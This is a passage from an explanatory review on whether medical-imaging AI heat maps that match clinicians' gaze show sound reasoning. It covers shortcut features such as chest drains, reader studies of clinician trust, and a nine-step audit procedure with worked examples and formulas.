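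The team then trained models to decline when the image was blank or did not belong to the question. Mirage replies to such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but one of the models also declined to answer for roughly 3.5–25% of valid images across four training runs. Learning to decline reduces one kind of failure, but a model that recognises that an X-ray belongs to the question can still rely on the drain instead of the lung.

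### Tests of which feature a model used

To learn which feature a model used, researchers need tests that separate features in the same place. Masking or repainting the whole region removes both the lung edge and the drain, so it can't show which one the model used. Changing one feature at a time gives four versions of the same X-ray. The scores below are again invented for illustration.

| Version of the X-ray | Score from classifier A | Score from classifier B |
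|---|---|---|
| Lung edge and drain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lung edge only | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Drain only | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Removing both features lowers both scores from 0.90 to 0.10, so that test can't distinguish the classifiers. Removing only the drain does distinguish them, because it lowers A's score by 0.02 and B's by 0.65. This second test would need software that can erase the drain without damaging the line beside it, and a control edit, such as erasing a harmless wire of similar shape nearby.

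Testing subgroups of real patients avoids editing images, but the groups may differ in other ways. For example, patients without drains may have smaller pneumothoraces, which are harder to see. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing patients with pneumothoraces of similar size. They also have to think of the right subgroup to test. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find subgroups automatically by grouping pneumothorax X-rays that the network represented similarly. In a group with many errors, 17% of the images had drains, compared with 84% in a group with few errors. The same method did not clearly separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays.

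Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, combined several kinds of test on chest X-rays. Two of the open models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detected none of 432 pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs). Both wrote fluent explanations that described signs of a collapsed lung and then said those signs were absent. Two others, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, detected 38% and 67% of the same cases.

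Kale and Bajwa first tested whether answers depended on the image at all. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient who had the opposite diagnosis, and separately made small edits that should not change the answer, such as a slight rotation. Their score is the share of answers that changed after the swap minus the share that changed after the small edits. Across seven findings, Lingshu scored 0.457 and MedGemma 0.418, while the two failing models scored below 0.1. A high score shows that the image affects the answer, but not which feature of the image does, because two patients' X-rays differ in many ways.

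They then tested for named concepts inside the models by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to detect pneumothorax from each model's internal activity just before it answered. On a second set of X-rays, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, the probe reached an AUC of 0.746 for HuatuoGPT and 0.716 for Qwen. Both models therefore held some information about the pneumothorax, or about something that tends to accompany it, but answered "no" every time.

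A drain could be that accompanying feature. When Kale and Bajwa included only pneumothoraces without a visible drain, the probe's AUC for Lingshu fell from 0.786 to 0.598. This suggests the probe had partly relied on drains, although there were only 92 such cases and a model had identified them. They then found the pattern of internal activity that indicated a drain and removed it from the probe's input. This changed the AUC by no more than 0.067 for any model.

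The two results support different conclusions. The models may represent drains in several ways, so removing one pattern leaves others, or the cases without drains may be harder. The radiologists' outlines do not resolve this, because an X-ray with a confirmed pneumothorax can still show a drain. A probe also cannot show whether a model uses the information it contains. To test whether a model relies on drains, researchers would have to remove the drain pattern inside the model while it runs and check whether its answer changes.

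## Do clinicians decide better when shown where the model looked?

Showing clinicians a heat map can improve their decisions, mostly because they follow the AI more often when it is right. There is much less evidence that maps help them catch its mistakes. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* covers 13 studies of whether explanations of any kind changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

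### Trust and calibrated trust

The claim that matching expert gaze makes a model trustworthy is partly a claim about the clinicians who use it. Trust is a clinician's willingness to rely on the AI. It is calibrated when the clinician relies on the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. A simple measure of calibration is the percentage of right advice the clinician follows minus the percentage of wrong advice they follow.

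A plausible map could make clinicians trust an AI more but judge less well when to trust it. In the invented example below, a radiologist reads 100 X-rays with an AI that is right on 80 of them. Each answer is yes or no, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

| | Without a map | With a plausible map |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 68 of 80 (85%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Follows wrong advice | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
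| Follows advice overall (trust) | 76% | 86% |
| Gap between right and wrong advice (calibration) | 45 points | 20 points |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

The map makes the radiologist slightly less accurate here, but with a better AI it would do the opposite. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

5a − 30(1 − a)

This is positive when a is above 30/35, or about 86%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same map would raise accuracy from about 84% to 87%, even though the radiologist would catch fewer of the AI's errors. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether a map improved calibration, so a reader study has to report results separately for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

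### Heat maps and boxes on X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test with radiologists. In it, 113 American radiologists judged whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Everyone saw the AI's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images with lesions and the accuracy on images without them, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the map added (the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups took about 10 seconds per image.

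Both groups of radiologists detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain from the heat map came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that the share of lesion-free X-rays judged correctly rose from about 68% to 77%.

Radiologists with the map followed right advice more often (82.1% compared with 72.4%) and overruled wrong advice less often (50.8% compared with 57.7%), so trust rose. The calibration gap also widened slightly, from 30 to 33 points, because the map increased reliance on right advice a little more than reliance on wrong advice. The figures for wrong advice are uncertain because the AI's accuracy on this set implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images.

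Senoner and colleagues conclude that heat maps helped experts both to follow right advice and to overrule wrong advice, but they found both effects only in their parallel experiment with factory workers, who checked circuit boards for defects. The workers overruled 96.9% of wrong advice when they saw a heat map and 86.4% when they didn't.

Two smaller studies also distinguish between correct and incorrect AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judged X-rays of arms and hands. They answered first without help, then after seeing a heat map, and again after seeing the AI's verdict. The AI was deliberately weak and got only 12 of the 21 examinations right.

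In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses on 180 chest X-rays. They read the X-rays with boxes they believed came from an AI, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, putting 96 on real lesions and 12 on healthy X-rays, over features that readers often mistake for lesions, such as overlapping ribs.

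| Study | Comparison | Correct answers when the advice was right | Correct answers when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | AI score alone → score and heat map | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Rainey and colleagues | No AI → heat map alone | 49.2% → 49.2% | 62.3% → 58.8% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | No AI → boxes | 71.9% → 89.2% | 86.1% → 63.9% |

The last row pools the three radiologists and compares real lesions with a correct box to healthy X-rays with a false one.

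In all three studies, readers made more mistakes with the map or box than without it when the AI's advice was wrong. In the radiographers' study, this drop in accuracy was small and could be due to chance. When the AI was right, the heat map alone did not improve the radiographers' accuracy, but adding the AI's verdict raised it to 62.6%. On examinations that showed a fracture or other abnormality, the heat map lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%, averaged over students and qualified staff, and adding the verdict raised it to 72.4%. The setting was far from clinical, as 43% of the participants used a mobile phone.

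The boxes had a much larger effect, but a box shows both a verdict and a location, so the experiment can't separate their effects. One radiologist relied on the boxes almost completely, finding 99% of the correctly marked lesions but only 2 of the 12 lesions that had no box. Without boxes, the same radiologist found 8 of those 12. When the boxes were correct, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner but took 4.9 seconds longer to finish reading, partly because they spent more time on the lesion and looked at more of the lungs.

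Radiologists were also swayed by wrong advice in a pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. They often consulted the heat map, and often did so before looking at the AI's suggestion. Even so, 72% of their diagnoses were wrong when the suggestion was wrong, and the size of their errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups.

The pattern may not be specific to images. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations and found that people followed right advice more often with them than without (74.6% compared with 69.9%), but overruled wrong advice about as often (37.7% compared with 40.0%).

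Some studies report gains without showing what happened when the AI was wrong. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. The maps matched the radiologists' outlines unusually well, with an average IoU of 0.72. But the radiologists had already seen every image once before they saw the maps, and that alone could have made them faster and more accurate.

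### Good maps on wrong answers

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, came closest to testing whether the quality of the match matters. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged an AI's advice on 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had separately rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for clinical correctness, which for a heat map is close to a rating of plausibility.

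Averaged over all images, none of the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy. Accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation when a highly rated map came with wrong advice or a poorly rated map came with right advice. When highly rated maps came with right advice and poorly rated maps with wrong advice, a map and text together improved accuracy. The participants seem to have used the quality of the explanation as a clue to whether the AI was right.

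That clue works only if a model's maps look worse when the model is wrong. Gaze supervision could weaken it, because a model trained to produce expert-looking maps might also produce them when it is wrong. A large difference in gaze agreement between the model's right and wrong answers would then be more useful to a clinician than high average agreement. This is an inference from ratings of Grad-CAM maps, since Kayser and colleagues did not use gaze. They also did not create a good and a bad map for the same image, so differences between images could explain part of the effect.

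Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much each one helped. They ranked heat maps last and thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the study made the two equally accurate. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points more accurate with maps than with text alone. They were also faster with maps than with text, taking 39.6 seconds per X-ray instead of 42.8, though they took only 36.0 seconds with no explanation.

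Other surveys show a similar gap between the explanations clinicians like and those that protect them from mistakes. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians to rate several kinds of explanation. A box combined with a written report rated highest, but across all the methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave saliency maps the lowest average score. One complaint was that the maps highlighted obvious structures more than the neighbouring areas, where an operation is most dangerous. The surgeons evidently disliked this mismatch with clinical priorities, but the ratings don't show whether a better match would have improved their decisions.

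### What clinicians look at when an AI advises them

If explanations help clinicians reject bad advice, clinicians might study them more closely when the advice looks wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested this with 19 intensive-care physicians in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The study was about drug doses, not medical imaging, and none of its explanations was a heat map.

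Each physician wore eye-tracking glasses and treated a mannequin in six simulated cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an invented AI's recommendation, and could then change their doses. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were extreme over- or underdoses. Beside each recommendation, a large screen showed four explanations at once:

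- how much better the AI judged its dose to be than the alternatives;
- how the predicted risk of death would change with the dose;
- which five pieces of patient data mattered most;
- which three past cases had influenced the AI most.

The physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. They also looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to detect reliably with 19 people. The physicians' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

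Rejection also varied by treatment. Clinicians' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from unsafe recommendations than from safe ones (0.30 compared with 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute). For fluid, the difference was about the same for unsafe and safe recommendations (155 and 171 millilitres an hour).

Nagendran and colleagues found no sign that the explanations kept physicians from following unsafe advice, but their study could not rule out such an effect because it had no comparison group without explanations. The explanations were also identical for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so physicians could not use them to spot a fault specific to the unsafe advice.

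Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 22 dentists as they looked for tooth decay on X-rays (*Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*). On half the images, the dentists could switch on an AI that coloured suspected decay and listed its findings at the side. With the AI available, the median time spent looking at the interface around the X-ray rose from 2.3 to 5.5 seconds. The dentists' eyes moved from the list of findings to the X-ray 912 times, compared with 131 when the AI was unavailable.

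Some of this shift was inevitable, because the side panel was largely empty without the AI. The dentists spent no less time looking at the X-ray itself, and the rise in total time from 87 to 109 seconds was not statistically significant. They typically switched the AI on a little before halfway through and kept it on for about a quarter of the time, which suggests they used it as a second opinion. Castner and colleagues did not analyse accuracy in this study, but they cite their earlier report that the AI helped dentists find more decay without more false alarms.

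*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that had learned from explanations annotated by dermatologists. The model marked a region of the skin lesion and named the feature it had found there. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with only the AI's diagnosis, then the same images with its explanation added. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because the explanations always came second, some of this small gain may be due to seeing the images again.

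The dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, both with explanations (22.7 compared with 16.7) and without them (19.6 compared with 14.2). In cases where the AI was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations.

None of these studies varied gaze agreement. A direct test would show clinicians the same X-ray and the same advice, and change only how closely the map matched expert gaze. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a suitable design for testing explanations in general, with six groups that pair safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. A gaze version could show whether a close match helps clinicians reject wrong advice or makes that advice more convincing. GazeX has not yet been tested in a reader study.

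## How to check a model against its own clinicians

A hospital or developer can check a model against its own clinicians in nine steps. The first six measure how closely the model's heat maps match where the clinicians look. The last three test whether the model's output depends on those places, whether the result holds for each patient group, and whether it still holds after an update. The procedure combines methods from separate studies of chest X-rays, faces and everyday photographs. The running example is a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays.

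### Step 1: State the claim

The claim should cover one finding and make clear what would refute it. An example is "On frontal chest X-rays from this hospital, hiding the area our radiologists examine for pneumonia lowers the model's pneumonia score more than hiding an equal area elsewhere." The team should write down the claim and its pass marks before computing any maps. Otherwise it can try several maps and scores and keep the combination that makes the model look best.

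The claim that "the model looks where radiologists look" is too vague to test, because a radiologist who reads an X-ray freely looks for every kind of abnormality, while a heat map for pneumonia concerns only pneumonia. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, computed Grad-CAM maps for 14 labels and combined them in several ways. The combination that best matched the radiologists' gaze was a plain average of all 14 maps, including those for diseases the patient did not have. A match between gaze and this average is not evidence about pneumonia in particular.

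### Step 2: Choose gaze or annotations

Expert annotations are suitable for checking a claim about the disease itself, because clinicians draw them after deciding what is there. Gaze data work better for claims about how the image is searched, such as whether the model takes account of the lung bases.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing AI explanations, suggests using several levels of reference, from precise outlines of the lesion to indirect contextual cues. For an enlarged heart, the first level could be the heart's outline and the second could be the edges of the chest, since radiologists compare the heart's width with the chest's.

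A hospital without an eye tracker can follow the whole procedure with annotations instead, scoring the match with IoU and the pointing game. The steps below are for gaze data, which need more care.

### Step 3: Record several local readers

Five readers is a reasonable target, because the team can then compare each reader with the average of the other four. All five should view the same images without seeing the model's output. The set should include normal X-rays and enough cases that the model gets wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, it will misread only about 10 of 100 random X-rays, so the team will have to add more misread cases and report them separately. Doctors seem to treat a good-looking map as a sign that the AI is right, so the team needs to know whether agreement falls when the model is wrong.

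The readers should also perform the task named in the claim. In *GazeVaLM* (Wong, Tliba and colleagues, 2026), 16 radiologists viewed the same 60 chest X-rays twice, once to diagnose them and once to judge whether each was real or AI-generated. They averaged 75.5 fixations per image when diagnosing and 26.8 when judging authenticity, although each fixation lasted about as long in both tasks. To check a claim about pneumonia, the team should therefore record gaze while the readers answer "Does this patient have pneumonia?" and not reuse gaze from another task.

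A dedicated eye tracker is more precise than a webcam, but webcams can reach more readers. Chanda and colleagues recorded 50 dermatologists by webcam, then ran a validation study with 25 others on a dedicated tracker. Some recordings will fail with any equipment. Duong, Johny and colleagues lost all the data from one participant, possibly because of severe short-sightedness, and seven single recordings from others (*Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, 2024). The team should report how many recordings it loses.

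Readers also differ in how long they fixate on each point. In a museum dataset analysed in *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026), visitors aged 75 and older spent about 23% longer on each fixation than those aged 19 to 34. Because a gaze map weights fixations by duration, slower readers would dominate an average map. Rescaling each reader's map to the same total before averaging prevents this.

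### Step 4: Compute two kinds of map and scramble the weights

The team should use at least two mapping methods that work differently, such as Grad-CAM and occlusion. If only one method's map matches the clinicians' gaze, the match may reflect the method more than the model.

Any settings should be chosen on images that are not used for the test. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) studied transformer models that caption photographs, each of which produced 32 attention maps per image. The team reported the map that best matched human gaze. They chose it by cross-validation, selecting a map on some of the images and checking the choice on the rest. Picking the best of 32 maps on the test images would raise the score partly by luck.

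As a control, the team then scrambles the network's weights and checks that the maps change. Scoring the scrambled network's maps against the gaze is also useful, because if they match it nearly as well as the original maps do, the agreement depends little on what the model learned.

### Step 5: Score the agreement

Four scores are commonly used. In the formulas below, P is the model's map, G is the gaze map, and f₁ to f_N are the positions of the reader's N fixations.

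Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the average height of the model's map at the places the reader looked, measured in standard deviations above the map's mean:

NSS = (1/N) Σᵢ ( P(fᵢ) − μ ) / s

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of P. A score of 0 is chance, and there is no fixed maximum.

The correlation compares the two maps over all n pixels and runs from −1 to 1:

ρ(P, G) = (1/n) Σₚ ( P(p) − μ_P )( G(p) − μ_G ) / ( s_P s_G )

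The KL divergence uses the two maps rescaled to add up to one, P′ and G′, and is 0 for a perfect match:

KL(G′ ‖ P′) = Σₚ G′(p) ln( G′(p) / P′(p) )

A few gaps in the model's map can dominate KL. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) took perfect maps of where people looked on 300 photographs and set a quarter of the brighter pixels to zero. The correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.85, but KL rose from 0 to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 for a map with the same value everywhere. A team that uses KL should smooth its maps first.

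The fourth score, shuffled AUC, is easier to explain after an example. Suppose the model's map for one X-ray has 16 cells:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **3** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The 16 values add up to 32, so the mean is 2. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 64, so the variance is 64/16 = 4 and the standard deviation is 2. In standard deviations from the mean, a cell with the value 0 is therefore at −1, a 2 is at 0, a 4 is at +1 and a 6 is at +2.

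A radiologist fixates once in each of B2, C2, C3, D3 and D4. The score is

NSS = (0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 1.2

The radiologist's fixations on a different patient's X-ray fall in B1, B2, B3, C2 and C3. Their score against the same map is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.4, which is above chance even though the radiologist was looking at a different image.

The cause is centre bias, the tendency of people to look near the middle of an image whatever it shows. The effect is especially strong on a chest X-ray because the lungs and heart are always in roughly the same place, so any map that is bright in the middle will match anyone's gaze fairly well.

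Sirotkina tested gaze prediction on webcam recordings of 2,993 American adults viewing news images. A map with only a bright spot in the centre predicted where they looked with an AUC of 0.715, while the best of the six prediction models she tested reached 0.692.

Shuffled AUC corrects for this bias by changing the comparison. Ordinary AUC is the chance that the model's map is higher at a fixation than at a random point in the image. Shuffled AUC replaces the random point with a fixation from another image:

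sAUC = Pr( P(f) > P(g) ) + ½ Pr( P(f) = P(g) )

Here f is a random fixation on this image and g is a random fixation from another image. A map that shows only where people generally look is equally likely to be higher at f or at g, so it scores about 0.5. In Sirotkina's data, the central spot fell to 0.502, below all six models.

In the worked example, pairing each of the radiologist's five fixations with each of the five from the other patient gives 25 pairs. The map is higher at the radiologist's fixation in 16 pairs and equal in 7. Ties count as half, so the shuffled AUC is (16 + 3.5) / 25 = 0.78. A shuffled correlation can be calculated similarly as ρ(P, G) − ρ(P, B), where B is the average gaze map from other images.

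The correction assumes the same general bias on every image, as *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) points out. An X-ray taken off-centre breaks that assumption, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues moved and stretched the average gaze map to fit each patient's lungs and heart.

Shuffling can also give a correct map a low score. If the disease lies where radiologists always look, as an enlarged heart does, a map that highlights it may score little better than chance. The team should report both the plain and the shuffled score.

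### Step 6: Set a floor and a ceiling

A correlation of 0.50 could be excellent or poor. To interpret it, the team needs a floor, which is the score that gaze from other patients' images gets on this image. It also needs a ceiling, which is the score of a second reader. The model's position between the two is

share = (model − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Bylinskii and colleagues give reference values for everyday photographs, each viewed by 39 people:

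| Map | Correlation | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gaze from one other image | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Bright spot in the centre | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Gaze of one other viewer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Estimate for unlimited viewers | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The choice of floor greatly affects the result. With one other viewer as the ceiling, a model with a correlation of 0.45 would be 76% of the way from floor to ceiling if the floor is another image's gaze map, but only 47% if the floor is the central spot. The gaze map from a single other image is easy to beat because it is patchy. An average over many other patients is harder to beat, so it is a safer floor.

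One reader's map is patchy too, so a smooth model map can score above 100% without the model searching better than a radiologist.

Failing to subtract a floor inflates the scores of maps that are much the same for every image. Christian and colleagues report alignment as a percentage of the human ceiling without subtracting a floor. Their highest-scoring models reached 81–89%, but the models' attention was spread widely over the image and changed less between tasks than people's gaze did.

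With shuffled scores, by contrast, a good result can look like failure. The best model in Sirotkina's study had a shuffled AUC of only 0.543, but a map built from the gaze of other people viewing the same image reached just 0.547. The model had therefore covered about nine tenths of the gap between the central spot's score and the gaze map's score.

### Grad-CAM against five radiologists

The 2021 comparison by Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used 91 chest X-rays from REFLACX that all five radiologists had read. They scored each map against the average gaze of four radiologists. They used the fifth radiologist's gaze as the ceiling and a plain outline of the lungs and the area between them as the floor.

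| Map | Correlation | Shuffled correlation | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth radiologist | 0.632 | 0.028 | 0.558 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | −0.187 | about 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM (best on the shuffled scores) | 0.343 | 0.029 | 0.529 |

Plain correlation is useless here because an outline drawn without any information about disease scores as well as a radiologist. A team that finds an uninformed baseline scoring this close to its clinicians should switch to a different metric before judging any model.

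Grad-CAM scored as high as the fifth radiologist on the shuffled correlation. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that, after the correction, heat maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as much as another radiologist's gaze does.

However, that ceiling is barely above zero (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.055), and a map unrelated to anyone's gaze would score about 0. The subtraction also hides that the radiologists' maps matched each other far more closely than Grad-CAM's maps matched theirs. The fifth radiologist's map had a correlation of 0.63 with the other radiologists' gaze and 0.60 with the average gaze on all the X-rays, while Grad-CAM's correlations were 0.34 and 0.31, so the margin was 0.03 for both.

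Grad-CAM's shuffled AUC was only halfway between chance and the fifth radiologist's score. Even that is generous, because Grad-CAM was the best of the eight maps the team scored on the same images.

A hospital can use the study to estimate roughly how many images it needs. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving the width of that confidence interval would take four times as many, or about 360 X-rays.

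Normal X-rays should be analyzed separately. The shuffled correlation between radiologists was 0.048 on the 74 abnormal images but −0.056 on the 17 normal ones. Without a finding to draw their gaze, the radiologists' gaze patterns resembled the average pattern more than they resembled each other. Agreement between radiologists therefore gives no meaningful ceiling for a model's score on normal images, though these images are still useful for studying false alarms.

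### Clinical geneticists against a face classifier

Duong and colleagues compared 22 clinicians with a network that recognises genetic conditions from photographs of faces. Each clinician viewed 16 faces, ten of which showed a genetic condition, for seven seconds per face. The team made the model's maps by occlusion.

People look at the eyes, nose and mouth of any face. To correct for this, Duong and colleagues subtracted the average gaze over all the images. They also cut the model's map down to the brightest 7% of the face, about the area the clinicians' gaze covered.

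On nine faces with a genetic condition, the model's map had an average IoU of 0.15 with the gaze of clinicians who had recognised that a condition was present. Two regions of equal size with that IoU share about a quarter of their area. Two regions placed at random, each covering 7% of the face, would have an IoU of about 0.04, so the match was better than chance but weak. The IoU between clinicians and non-clinicians was 0.47.

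The 0.47 is an imperfect ceiling because it compares two different groups of people and covers all 16 faces. Splitting the clinicians in half and comparing the two halves' average maps on the same nine faces would give a better one. The KL results also show a larger difference for the model (11.15) than between the groups of people (2.73), but KL is least reliable when most pixels are zero, as they were after the team's processing.

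The network still separated affected from unaffected faces without error on these images. Duong and colleagues don't regard either way of looking as superior. They note that an expert may spot the decisive clue at once and then spend the remaining time looking at less obvious features. In that case, gaze is a poor record of what mattered. They also caution that 16 images are too few to generalise from.

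### Step 7: Run intervention tests

The team now masks or repaints the region that the clinicians examined, and does the same to an equal area elsewhere as a control. The control is essential because the edit itself can change the model's output. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example in which hiding a small part of a photograph made convolutional networks choose the wrong class, whichever part was hidden.

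An invented audit shows why a good agreement score is not enough. A hospital compares its pneumonia model's Grad-CAM maps with the gaze of five radiologists. The average correlation is 0.20 for gaze from other patients, 0.60 for a second reader and 0.50 for the model:

(0.50 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.75

The model has covered 75% of the possible range, and a hospital that stopped testing here would probably approve it. The team then selects an X-ray on which the radiologists' gaze and the heat map both fall on a cloudy area in the lower right lung.

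| Version of the X-ray | Model's probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 |
| Agreed region masked | 0.85 |
| Equal area elsewhere masked | 0.40 |

The model fails because hiding the cloudy area that everyone agreed on should have lowered the probability more than hiding the control region did. Hiding the cloudy area lowered it by only 0.05, while hiding the control region lowered it by 0.50. The model's answer for this X-ray hardly depended on the cloudy area, so the heat map was a poor guide to how the model reached it.

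The next step is to find out what the control region contains. It might contain a metal token or a tube, which would point to a shortcut. It might contain a second patch of pneumonia that the readers noticed only briefly, so a radiologist should look at it again. The network might also have reacted to the mask itself. The first mask had little effect, so a general sensitivity to masks is unlikely, but a mask in that position could still make the image unusual enough to change the output.

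To separate these explanations, the team can repeat the test at several control positions, and repaint each area instead of covering it with a black box. It can also repaint the whole background, as Xiong and colleagues did, and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

A result from one X-ray proves little either way, so the team should run the test on every image with the finding. They should then report the average difference between the two drops and the share of images on which the clinicians' region had the larger effect.

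### Step 8: Test subgroups

A model can do well on average but fail for a particular group. The smile detector that Bang and colleagues trained on biased photographs looked accurate overall. But in the two rare groups, where going by hair colour gives the wrong answer, it was right only 15% of the time in one and 47% in the other.

A hospital should compare the model's accuracy, agreement score and intervention test result across at least these groups: scanners, wards, portable and fixed X-ray machines, men and women, age groups, and patients with and without treatment devices. The floor and ceiling may also differ between groups, so the hospital should calculate them separately for each group with enough images.

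If the team suspects a shortcut, it can score the heat maps against the suspected feature. Bang and colleagues did this with their digit classifiers, using the coloured square in the corner as the region of interest. The map peaked on the square in 93.7% of images for the network that had learned the shortcut, and in none for the other. A hospital could outline the metal token or the chest drain in the same way. When the suspected feature overlaps the disease, only a test that changes one feature at a time can show which one the model uses.

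### Step 9: Report, and repeat after each update

A useful report lets another hospital repeat the check. It should contain:

- the written claim and its pass marks;
- the number of readers and images, the question the readers answered, and how many recordings failed;
- each mapping method with its settings, and its result with scrambled weights;
- the plain and shuffled scores, with the floor, the ceiling and confidence intervals;
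- the results of the intervention tests, including every control region;
- the results for each subgroup, including those too small to support a conclusion.

The team should repeat the check whenever the developer updates the model, even if accuracy stays the same, because retraining alone can change which features a model relies on, as it did with the smile detectors. The gaze recordings remain valid, so repeating the check mainly takes computing time. If the scanner or image processing changes, the team also needs new images.

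The developer should never train on the audit images or tune the model to the agreement score, since either would weaken the score as evidence.

### The four possible outcomes

In the table, a match means that the agreement score passes the threshold set in advance. The model is dependent on the clinicians' region if hiding that region lowers the model's output clearly more than hiding control regions does.

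| Outcome | What it permits one to conclude |
|---|---|
| Match, dependent | The model uses something in the region that clinicians examine. It may still be the wrong feature, such as a drain beside the lung edge. |
| Match, not dependent | The agreement is not evidence of sound reasoning. The model may use a shortcut, or it may have enough evidence elsewhere to do without this region. |
| No match, dependent | The model uses the clinicians' region, but the heat map does not show it. The mapping method is at fault, or the score is unsuitable, and neither is a reason to reject the model. |
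| No match, not dependent | The model probably relies on something else. That could be a shortcut or a real sign that clinicians do not use, and tests at other hospitals can help to tell which. |
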